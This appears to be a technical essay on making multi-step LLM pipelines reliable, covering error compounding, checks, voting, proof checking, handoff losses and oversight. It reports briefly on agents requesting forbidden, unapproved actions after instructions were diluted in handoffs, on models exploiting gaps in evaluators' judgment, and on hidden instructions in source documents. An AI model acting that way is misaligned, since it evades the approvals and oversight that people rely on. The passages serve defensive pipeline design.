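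In a survey of 27 companies with AI products in *AlphaEval* (2026), seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, reports that informal "vibe checks" are a common first test and that practitioners often find automated metrics close to useless. One participant turned their impressions into explicit criteria by noting what they liked or disliked about each output, which resembles the grading in EvalGen. A team can write such criteria into a contract.

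## How fast do errors compound, and when does checking each step stop them?

A 5% error rate may be acceptable for a single step, but each further step in a pipeline is another chance for an error. If a pipeline has *n* steps, each step is independently right with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the result, then the whole run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
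|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

If each step is right 95% of the time, the four-step filing pipeline would produce a correct report 81% of the time, and a ten-step pipeline only 60%. Small differences in step accuracy have large effects in long chains. A benchmark would hardly distinguish a step that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time, but a chain of 100 such steps would be right 37% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

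*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Ghomi, 2026) reports a measured success rate for one kind of step. Its workflow system ran at three clinics in 2025, and each of its 8,728 runs had to create an order in the clinic's electronic health records. This call succeeded 97.08% of the time. If a run needed ten independent calls with that success rate, all ten would succeed in 74% of runs, though this is an extrapolation because each run had only one measured call. Most of the failures came from the records system rather than a model, for example when a doctor lacked permission to place orders in a department.

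### Why real chains can do better or worse

The formula assumes that steps fail independently. In the clinics they probably would not, because success rates differed between clinics, at 98.96%, 100% and 88.90%. If every run made ten calls and stayed at one clinic, about 90% of runs at the first clinic would succeed and only 31% at the third. The average over all runs would be 79% instead of 74%. When failures cluster in the same runs, fewer runs fail, because several failures in one run still count as one failed run.

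A run can also produce a correct result despite an error. For example, a missing scale doesn't affect a report that gives only the growth rate. The reviewing step may catch a mistake from an earlier step.

In the other direction, the formula can overestimate the pipeline's reliability if a developer measured each step on inputs that it will not receive in the pipeline. In the earlier example of a model update, the extraction step started returning full amounts, while the writing step's prompt still assumed thousands. If the writing step's test records were also in thousands, both steps could pass 95% of their own tests while the pipeline almost always failed. The *p* in the formula therefore has to be a step's reliability on the inputs it actually gets from earlier steps.

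### Adding an imperfect check

A check after each step can stop an error before it spreads, but it can also damage correct work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes such a check with four rates:

- The catch rate *c* is the chance that the check flags a wrong output.
- The fix rate *r* is the chance that the program then repairs it.
- The false-alarm rate *f* is the chance that the check flags a correct output.
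- The breakage rate *b* is the chance that the "repair" of a correct output makes it wrong.

A step now ends with a correct output if it was right and survived the check, or if it was wrong and the program repaired it. Its reliability becomes

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*,

and *n* steps succeed together with probability (*p*′)ⁿ. Two invented checks show how much the four rates matter when *p* is 0.95.

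| | Accurate check | Overactive check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *c* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fix rate *r* | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate *f* | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Breakage rate *b* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reliability of a checked step *p*′ | 0.9685 | 0.9055 |
| Success over ten steps (60% without checks) | 73% | 37% |

For the accurate check, *p*′ is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.56, or 0.9685. The overactive check repairs 1.25% of all outputs and spoils 5.7%, so the pipeline would do better without it.

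A check helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*. At 95% reliability there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so *cr* has to be more than 19 times *fb*. At 99% it has to be more than 99 times *fb*. The accurate check's ratio of *cr* to *fb* is 56, so with a model that is right 99% of the time, it would lower success over ten steps from 90% to 87%. Developers therefore need to measure their checks again after a model improves.

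The formula counts every unrepaired error as a failure, whether or not anyone notices it. With the accurate check, 3.15% of steps end in a wrong output, including 1.2% where the check caught the error but the repair failed. If the program tests the repaired output again, it can often stop the run in these cases and give the analyst an error message instead of a false report. A check with a poor fix rate can still be worth having to stop bad runs, provided that it rarely raises false alarms.

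### What one company's check caught

Dastidar measured these rates in Leni, an AI business analyst that Dastidar's own company sells, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook, and the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculated every formula. A small model trained for the purpose then compared the new values with the task. If it flagged a problem, Opus tried to fix the workbook, and the small model checked it again. The checking step ran on 397 of the tasks.

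| | Workbook was right | Workbook was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check approved it | 357 | 32 |
| Check flagged it | 0 | 8, of which Opus repaired 6 |

The catch rate was 8 out of 40, or 0.20, and the fix rate was 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Both estimates are rough because so few workbooks were wrong. The check raised no false alarms, so the breakage rate is unknown. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%, but even if it were, and every false alarm spoiled a correct workbook, the check would fix more workbooks than it broke.

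These rates describe whole tasks, not single steps. The check was safe to use but missed four out of five errors, so a check with the same rates on each of ten steps would raise success from 60% to only 65%.

The check also contributed little to Leni's overall result. Opus alone solved 80.25% of the tasks, prompts and supporting code raised this to 89.75%, and the check added another 1.5 points to reach 91.25%. The check rescued six tasks when the small model did it, but only two when Opus checked its own workbooks. Dastidar attributes this difference to the small model's independence, but the small model also had special training, and the experiment, which was run only once, did not separate the two effects.

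Dastidar expects checks to be worth more in longer chains, but found no clear evidence of this in a second benchmark with longer tasks. In the formula, each added step increases the relative gain from checking but lowers the chance of success. Over 100 steps, the accurate check raises success from 0.6% to 4%. A chain of that length needs steps that are right about 99.9% of the time after checking. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a check that misses a fifth of all errors cannot achieve that.

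### Voting among repeated calls

A program can also reduce errors without testing for correctness, by calling a model several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose each of three replies is wrong 5% of the time, independently. At least two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. This is an upper limit on the vote's error rate, because wrong replies form a majority only if at least two of them match. With such a vote at every step, a ten-step pipeline would succeed at least 93% of the time instead of 60%.

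Adding voters reduces the error rate quickly, to 0.12% with five and about one in a million with 13. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a voting system they built for the software company Lyzr. It divides a task into small actions, has five model calls carry out each one, and groups replies that mean nearly the same. If no group is large enough, it adds voters, up to 13. They report 3.4 wrong actions per million, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing, from models that are individually wrong 5% of the time.

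That number is hard to believe. Showing a rate this low with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 actions without an error. The method also adds voters only when the first five votes give no clear result. If all wrong votes give the same answer, as the formula assumes, at least four of the first five will match on a wrong answer about 30 times per million, and the system will accept that answer without adding voters.

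Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Extraction records suit it well, but two drafts of a report will almost never match word for word. A program that groups texts by similarity instead might count a correct record and one with its figures swapped between years as agreeing, because the two texts are so similar.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete a chain of over a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. To have a 90% chance of completing it without an error, a system needs an error rate of at most about one in ten million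 per step.

They made every move a separate step. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, and the model had to reply with the next move and the new position. The program called the model until one reply was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a vote is right with probability *p* and there is a single competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

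*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

At 95% accuracy per call and *k* = 3, the step fails 0.015% of the time and takes about 3.3 calls on average. It fails about one-fiftieth as often as a three-way majority vote while using only slightly more calls, because the rule makes extra calls only when the replies disagree.

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the chain. For a 90% chance of finishing without an error, if each voter is right 95% of the time, the winning answer needs a lead of 2 votes for ten steps, 4 for a thousand and 6 for a million. In this model, compounding errors are no longer an obstacle, because the computation per step rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

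This works only if the program votes after every small step. If one call made 100 moves, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole reply would have only a 0.6% chance of being right, and two replies would hardly ever match. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. By their formula, blocks of 100 moves would cost about 160 times as much per move as single moves. This is a strong argument for splitting a task when the task allows it.

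In the experiment, the small model GPT-4.1 mini solved the whole puzzle without error using *k* = 3. About one in a thousand of its votes was wrong. But some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If all steps had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. They were both wrong far more often than that when the program repaired badly formatted replies and allowed long ones.

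The remedy was to discard every reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and call the model again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, usually because the reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Verma's results, by contrast, favoured stripping code-block markers from a reply before checking it. The right choice probably depends on the fault. A marker around a valid record is harmless, but in the puzzle, bad formatting was often a sign of bad reasoning. A developer can test for this by comparing how often repaired replies are correct with how often replies that needed no repair are.

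This puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Every position has one right move, the prompt supplied the strategy, and the division into steps was obvious. Ordinary code can solve it too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They were testing whether a model can carry out a known plan, not whether it can make one. Most importantly, voting requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at some step, adding votes makes it more certain to win.

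### When voters fail together

The formulas for voting rely on independence far more than *p*ⁿ does. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a simple model from safety engineering in which some failures have a shared cause that makes all the voters fail at once. If each of three voters is wrong 5% of the time and a fifth of these failures are shared, all three fail from the shared cause 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, each voter fails independently with probability 0.04 / 0.99, or about 4.04%, and at least two fail 0.48% of the time. The overall failure rate of the majority vote is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048, or about 1.5%.

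| Share of failures with a common cause | Error of a three-way vote | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 93% |
| One fifth | 1.5% | 86% |
| All | 5% | 60% |

Additional voters can remove only the independent part. With a hundred voters, the error would still be 1%.

Long before language models, some software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, so that a vote among the versions would override each team's mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 versions, written separately by student programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

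One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every voter, as Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985. Suppose 90% of filings are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 41%. The average is still 5%. Even if three voters fail independently on each filing, the majority is wrong on 37% of the hard filings and 3.7% of all filings, which is only slightly better than the 5% for a single call. In a chain, uneven difficulty is an advantage. If the same filings are hard at all ten steps, 81% of runs succeed, compared with 60% if every filing had a 5% error rate at each step.

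Language models also share errors for other reasons, such as similar training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a second source. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. As models improve, voting may therefore become less useful, though also less necessary.

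This measures whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's correlation of 0.56 between three leading judge models reflects how often the models are wrong together. Both kinds of overlap make a vote less reliable, because a wrong answer wins only when enough models err on the same question and choose the same answer.

Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between errors in calls to the same model. It fell to 0.18 when they raised the randomness of the replies and to 0.08 when they used models from different families. They also derived an upper limit on the error of a vote with correlation *ρ*: (1 − *ρ*) times the error with independent voters, plus *ρ* times the error of one voter. With their lowest correlation, 0.08, the limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the formula does not support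 the claimed 3.4 per million. They conclude that the system would tolerate a correlation of 0.99, which must be an algebra mistake. By the same formula, guaranteeing 3.4 errors per million with 13 voters would require a correlation below about 0.00005.

A small experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues illustrates the effect of voting. Three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each.

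| | Wrong lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote of the three | 1 of 90 |

The vote kept 36 of the 37 individual errors out of the final results, but GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well. A developer who can tell which model is best may gain nothing from adding two weaker ones. All seven of Gemini's errors were on the same substance, so a vote among repeated calls to Gemini would probably have failed on it too. The experiment covered only nine substances, too few to show how often different models fail on the same input.

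The one failed vote occurred because a call to Gemini failed. The program then required the two remaining models to agree, but one of them had left out a statement. The code that counts the votes can therefore also fail, and adding more voters does not protect against this. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if this code failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

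Voting also cannot correct an error in the input that all the voters receive. If an earlier step cuts the heading "in thousands" from the filing, three different models may all return $540,000. The same applies to judge models. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. A judge's catch rate *c* is lowest for errors that it shares with the model it checks, so a developer who measures *c* with artificial errors may overestimate it.

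### Steps that a program can prove

Voting and judge models always leave some chance that a wrong step passes. A proof checker removes nearly all of that chance. In the language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every logical step follows from the rules. In Dastidar's terms, the catch rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. A model may fail a hundred times to prove the same statement, but the kernel rejects each invalid proof, so errors add time without accumulating.

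Checking each step has allowed AI agents to build extremely long chains. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that divides a proof into a tree of smaller statements and tracks which ones depend on which. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. If each theorem had an independent 99.9% chance of being right and nobody had checked them, the chance of all being right would be less than one in a trillion.

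The method does not depend on one platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines of Lean.

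Lean rejects a bad argument whoever wrote it. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for a theorem that the classification needs, and proved the theorem another way. Correlated errors do not matter here either, because agents that share a false belief will all fail to prove it, even though it would win a vote among them.

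The chain of proofs is sound for the same reason as Hoare's rule of composition. Each theorem's statement works like a contract, so a later proof can rely on it regardless of how the theorem was proved. People do not have to read the intermediate statements, because if an agent writes one that is true but useless, the next proof will fail and the agent will have to try something else.

Someone has to read the final statement, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so no agent had added its own assumption. The classification is harder to confirm because its statement depends on definitions of families of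 groups. If one of these definitions were too broad, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove.

In the filing pipeline, only the calculation step comes close to this, because code can recompute its result. A checker can't prove that the extraction step read the right row of a table, because there is no formal definition of the right row. Leni had the same problem with its spreadsheets. LibreOffice could recalculate every formula, but a model still had to judge whether the results matched the user's request, and it approved 32 workbooks that were wrong.

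## What is lost at the handoffs between steps, and where should the checks go?

A pipeline can give a misleading answer even if every step does what its prompt asks. The formula *p*ⁿ accounts for mistakes steps make, but a step can also leave out something a later step needs. Suppose half of the company's growth came from buying a competitor, and the filing explains this in a note below the revenue table. The extraction step correctly returns 480,000 and 540,000, and the calculation step correctly returns 12.5%. The writing step doesn't receive the note, so it describes the company's sales as strong.

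### What it costs to hide the original task

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss on mathematics problems. They compared a pipeline in which each step after the first received only the previous step's output with a version in which those steps also received the original problem. The model, instructions and limit on reply length stayed the same, so the difference in accuracy comes from hiding the problem. They call this loss in accuracy the decomposition tax.

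The study tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500, using 200 problems for each measurement. The largest loss in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 with a four-step pipeline. The table also gives results for the three newest models tested.

| Model (MATH-500) | Later steps see only the previous output | Every step sees the problem | Single call |
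|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

With this pipeline, 17 of 20 models did clearly worse on MATH-500, and 16 of 20 did clearly worse on GSM-Hard, when later steps could not see the problem.

Bu and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt helps a model even if the extra text contains nothing useful. They gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, in which blanks replaced all but at most one word of the problem. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1 point lower than with no extra text, so the models needed the content of the problem. They did not run the placebo test on MATH-500.

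A single call did better than either version in all four rows of the table. Over all runs of the four-step pipeline, the version that included the problem in every step beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. When the version that hid the problem scored more than five points below a single call, showing the problem again closed a median of 63% of the gap. If a task fits comfortably into one call, a developer therefore needs a reason other than accuracy to split it.

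### What the earlier step writes down

In a three-step pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied what one step had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. One instruction accounted for much of the drop in gemma-3-12B's score on MATH-500. The table gives the points lost in each case.

| What the step had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
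| The same, plus "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |

For example, if a problem says that Anna has three times as many stamps as Ben and that together they have 24, a list of quantities might contain only "3" and "24". No later step could work out from that list that Anna has 18. Adding the clause about relationships to the list instruction reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

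In the filing pipeline, the extraction step has to return something like a list, because a gate needs fields that code can read. The record can still include relationships. It could have a field for anything in the filing that affects the comparison between the two years, such as an acquisition or a restatement.

### Which step should see the source again

A developer with a tight budget might show the original task to only one later step. In a pipeline whose second step condensed its message to the third, Bu and colleagues found that showing the task to the third step worked better than showing it to the second, even though everything afterwards depends on the second. This held for all seven models on both benchmarks.

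For gemma-3-12B, showing the problem to the third step alone recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that the pipeline gained when every step saw it. Showing it to the second step alone lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On MATH-500, showing it to the second step alone slightly lowered accuracy for all seven models, presumably because that step still had to condense whatever it read. In the filing pipeline, it is therefore better to give the revenue table and its notes to the writing step than to the calculation step, which needs only two numbers.

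### Predictions that failed

Bu and colleagues found that showing half of a problem's words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered only 15–40%. They had predicted that half the words would recover at least 30%, one of several predictions they recorded in advance that were wrong. A developer who passes on an excerpt of the source should therefore check that it includes everything the next step needs.

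They also proposed a rule that a step limited to writing down an expression would lose accuracy, while a step with room to reason would rebuild what was missing. They fixed the rule's predictions before running two new pipelines. Of the four decisive predictions, three failed and the fourth could not be scored. In one of the new pipelines, the step with room to reason lost more accuracy than the other step with all four models. With gemma-3-12B, it lost 46 points against the other step's 9. The loss may fall mainly on whichever step requires the hardest reasoning, but the experiment can't separate this from other explanations. For now, a developer has to find the step that loses the most by showing the source to one step at a time and measuring the difference.

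The researchers originally planned to test a program that reads a pipeline's prompts and chooses which steps should see the problem. They withdrew that plan's seven main predictions after the experiments had ended, and their data contradict five of them. The measured losses do not depend on those predictions, but the explanations for the losses are still weak.

The results also may not carry over to other pipelines. All the models are small compared with the leading ones, which may write fuller handoffs. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the loss was smaller on a simple task with letters in all four comparisons across two models. Popular frameworks usually pass on more than the previous message.

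### How a false number turns into a sentence

A handoff can also make an existing error harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a pipeline much like the running example. A "researcher" extracted figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" wrote a 300–500-word report, and a "reviewer" checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

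In their illustration, a filing lists Boeing's cost of goods sold as $63.1 billion, but the first step gives $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%. The writer turns this into a paragraph about cost pressure and supply chains, and the reviewer approves it because it is well argued. A person correcting the report would then have to change the original figure, the percentage and the explanation.

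To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures into the first step's output for 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two detectors, GPT-4o and a program, then examined the output of every step. GPT-4o had no source to check against and could judge only whether a claim seemed plausible, while the program compared numbers with reference values.

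| Output examined | GPT-4o without a source | Number comparison | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analysis | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors did worse after the figures had passed through more steps. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the percentages are shares of all 346 figures, and neither detector could find a false figure in the report if the writer had left it out.

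A better judge model doesn't solve the problem if it isn't given the source. Of five models that examined the extracted figures, Qwen3.5-397B did best, at 87.0%. Dollar amounts were harder for it than percentages, because a cost that is 15% too high can still look normal for a large company.

### Was it the timing of the checks?

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one compared the numbers after the last step, and one had a gate after each handoff.

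| | No check | Final check | Gates at the handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false figure left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rating for internal consistency (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment does not support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because the final check could only detect errors. No step came after it, and the program neither corrected the report nor withheld it. The 2.3-point difference from the version with no check must therefore be chance variation. The gates marked false values and instructed the next step to use the corrected ones, so the experiment compares correcting errors with not correcting them.

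A final check would probably have done much better if a program had used its result to stop the report or return it to the writer. In the first experiment, the number comparison still found 67.1% of the false figures after the last step.

The results of the individual gates are better evidence for checking early. The three gates together caught 266 of the false figures, and the first gate alone caught 261, so the second and third added only five. That count may understate how well the later gates worked. The third gate's detection rate of 10.7% is again a share of all 346 figures, but only 24.6% of these were still in the text at that point. It caught roughly 43% of the false figures it could have found.

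Singh and Pawar also multiply the three gates' miss rates and get 10.6%, the share of false figures that would escape every gate if the gates' misses were independent. The actual share was 23.1%. The gates all compared numbers in the same way, so they tended to miss the same figures.

The reference values are the main reason to expect less from such gates in practice. In the detection experiment, the program compared each number with the benchmark's correct answers, its evidence passages, and the first step's output before the researchers changed it. Singh and Pawar do not list the gates' references separately, but they describe the gates as the same kind of number comparison, so the references were probably the same. If so, the first gate could compare a false figure with a saved copy of the original, which a real pipeline does not have. If the model misreads the filing, the gate can use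 only the filing, and a simple number comparison would miss that the two years were swapped.

The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the corrections. In 87 of the 266 cases, the gate flagged the false value but the right one never reached the report, which left a gap in the text. These gaps explain part of the lower consistency rating. *VReAct* (2026) proposes a design for checking agents in which the surrounding program enforces a check's verdict, so the model can't ignore it. With a structured record, the program can replace the false field itself before the next step starts.

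### A reviewer needs the source

The reviewer in the financial pipeline could not compare the draft with the filing. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to the source helps a reviewer. The study put a false intermediate result into the first step of a four-step mathematics pipeline and ran four open-weight models on 120 problems each. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the reviewer could see the original problem.

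For two of the models, the reviewer that was not given the problem did not change a single outcome. For the other two, it lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points when there was no false result to find.

Showing the problem to ordinary steps helped too. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy after the false result was about 21% when no later step saw the problem, 53% when only the next step saw it, and 60% when all three later steps did. Showing it to only the next step added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used roughly 900 per problem.

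A developer who wants the reviewing step to catch a wrong revenue figure should give it the filing as well as the extraction record and the draft. Passing on every earlier message instead of the filing is not enough, because those messages include the one with the wrong figure. When all the later steps could already see the problem, adding the earlier outputs made no clear difference for three models and lowered the fourth's accuracy by 7.5 points.

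Errors do not always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), up to three models revised an answer in turn, each seeing the original question and all the earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The models all worked on the same answer, so no step had to turn a checkable number into a narrative.

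### Conditions that turn into remarks

Handoffs can weaken instructions as well as lose facts. Suppose the extraction step finds both an original and a restated figure for 2024 and adds an instruction not to publish a growth rate until the analyst has chosen between them. A summary might reduce this to "some figures were restated". The writing step would then receive the fact without the instruction, and may include a growth rate before the analyst has chosen.

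In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested handoffs using invented office tasks in which a required approval was missing. A reviewing model always noticed the problem at the start. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the approval as mandatory, and the next model requested the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the researchers passed on the original record instead, the approval was always presented as mandatory and no model requested a forbidden action.

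They then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored four pieces of information: that the action had to stop, what was missing, who could approve it, and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden requests fell from 85.2% to 0%. Telling the acting model to check for authorisation reduced them to 1.6% but left the message damaged. A test of the final action alone would have passed, even though another step that relied on the same message could still have gone wrong.

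The acting model had instructions to treat mere caveats as non-binding, which probably raised the failure rates. A developer can avoid the risk by storing such a condition as a field that code reads. The program would then not start the writing step until the analyst has chosen a figure, no matter how a model words the summary.

### Text that never reaches the model

Sometimes ordinary code loses information before any model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines an agent that looks for faults in Linux systems. The agent's code cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters. It shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window. One field near the start was present in 99.3% of the shortened results, while one near the end was present in only 4.7%.

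In a controlled test, the agent found the right process in 15 of 15 runs with shortened results and 14 of 15 with complete ones. With shortened results, it made a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53 because it had to find the missing information another way. A harder test used a large recording from a real system, where the evidence in the missing field was hard to find elsewhere. The agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and 0 of 5 with shortened ones. These tests had too few runs to show how much shortening the results reduces accuracy.

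The filing pipeline usually has no other way to get text that the program cuts. If the cut comes before the revenue table, the extraction step can only report "not found" or invent a figure. The precondition that the text includes the income statement would catch this, provided that code checks the text the model will receive. Sehgal and colleagues also point out that one can't tell from a log of delivered results what the program removed earlier. The trace should therefore store both the original filing and the text in the request.

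### One prompt or five

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, compared one long prompt with a chain of five in 480 runs of a realistic data task. Six models had to combine 12 files of government appointments in New Brunswick, identify reappointments, calculate yearly rates, run a regression and draw a chart. The model wrote a single program when given one prompt, and five programs that ran in order when given the chain.

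The single prompt generally led to more completed runs. Gemini Flash 3 was the most extreme case. It completed every run with one prompt and none with five, because its second program always looked for a file in the wrong place and the remaining three never ran. Each program had one attempt, and the error message was never sent back to the model. A retry that included the message would probably have fixed this simple fault, so the result is stronger evidence against chains without error handling than against chains in general.

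A completed run could still give a different answer from the human analysis. Most differences arose when the models identified reappointments and calculated rates, where the instructions did not say how to handle ties and missing values. A few single-prompt runs would have suggested a statistically significant relationship that the human analysis did not find, while none of the completed five-prompt runs did. A check on the regression code would not have caught this, because the regression could be correct and still give a different result once the models' earlier choices had changed the data.

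### Placing the checks in the filing pipeline

A pipeline should check each fact while it is still in a form that code can compare with its source, and pass the source to any step that has to interpret or review the fact.

| Point in the pipeline | What the program can check | What it can no longer see from this output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before extraction | The request contains the whole revenue table, its headings and its notes | – |
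| After extraction | Number, year, scale and column, each against the filing | – |
| After calculation | The growth rate, by recomputing it from the record | A missing scale |
| After writing | Every figure in the draft, against the record | Whether a figure in the record came from the right row |
| After review | Whether the draft passed, before the program publishes it | Why the reviewer approved it |

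The gate after extraction should come first, because correcting an error there keeps it out of every later step. The final check is still needed, since the writing step can introduce its own errors, and it must be able to stop the report or send it back. This check is easier to build if the writing step attaches the identifier of an extraction record to each figure, so that code does not have to infer which number a sentence refers to.

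Passing the source filing along uses extra tokens and exposes every step that reads it to any instructions hidden in it. The writing and reviewing steps could instead receive only the revenue table with its headings and notes, which limits the exposure but could leave out something relevant. A developer can test the excerpt by running the same filings with the excerpt and with the full document, then comparing how many reports are correct.

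## Does splitting a task into steps make it easier to oversee?

Splitting a task into steps often reduces accuracy, so a developer needs another reason to do it. The usual reason is oversight, because people who could not judge a whole answer may still be able to judge each small step. An analyst may not have time to read a 200-page filing and decide whether it supports a report, but can quickly check whether one number comes from the right row of a table.

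### Factored cognition

In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller proposed the factored cognition hypothesis, that people can split tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues applied it at the research organisation Ought in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). They gave two reasons for supervising the process as well as the result. First, users of a long-range forecast need to see the assumptions and evidence behind it, because its quality depends on them. Second, a model that learns only from how good its answers look has an incentive to exploit gaps in its evaluators' judgment.

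In one method, a developer writes a simple chain of model calls and runs it on papers with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer opens the trace, finds the call that failed, and either improves that step or splits it into smaller steps.

| Task | Before | After | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
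| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The traces made the faults much easier to find. In the second task, 80% of the errors were replies that wrongly said the paper did not mention the information. The traces showed that all 51 of these errors came from the step that selects passages, so the developers knew to improve that step before the one that writes the answer.

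The traces also corrected the developers' own expectations. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo at all, they combined two methods. One copied how they read papers themselves, by looking at each group of participants, and the other simply asked about every paragraph. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, almost entirely because of the paragraph method. (A plain keyword search reached 94%.)

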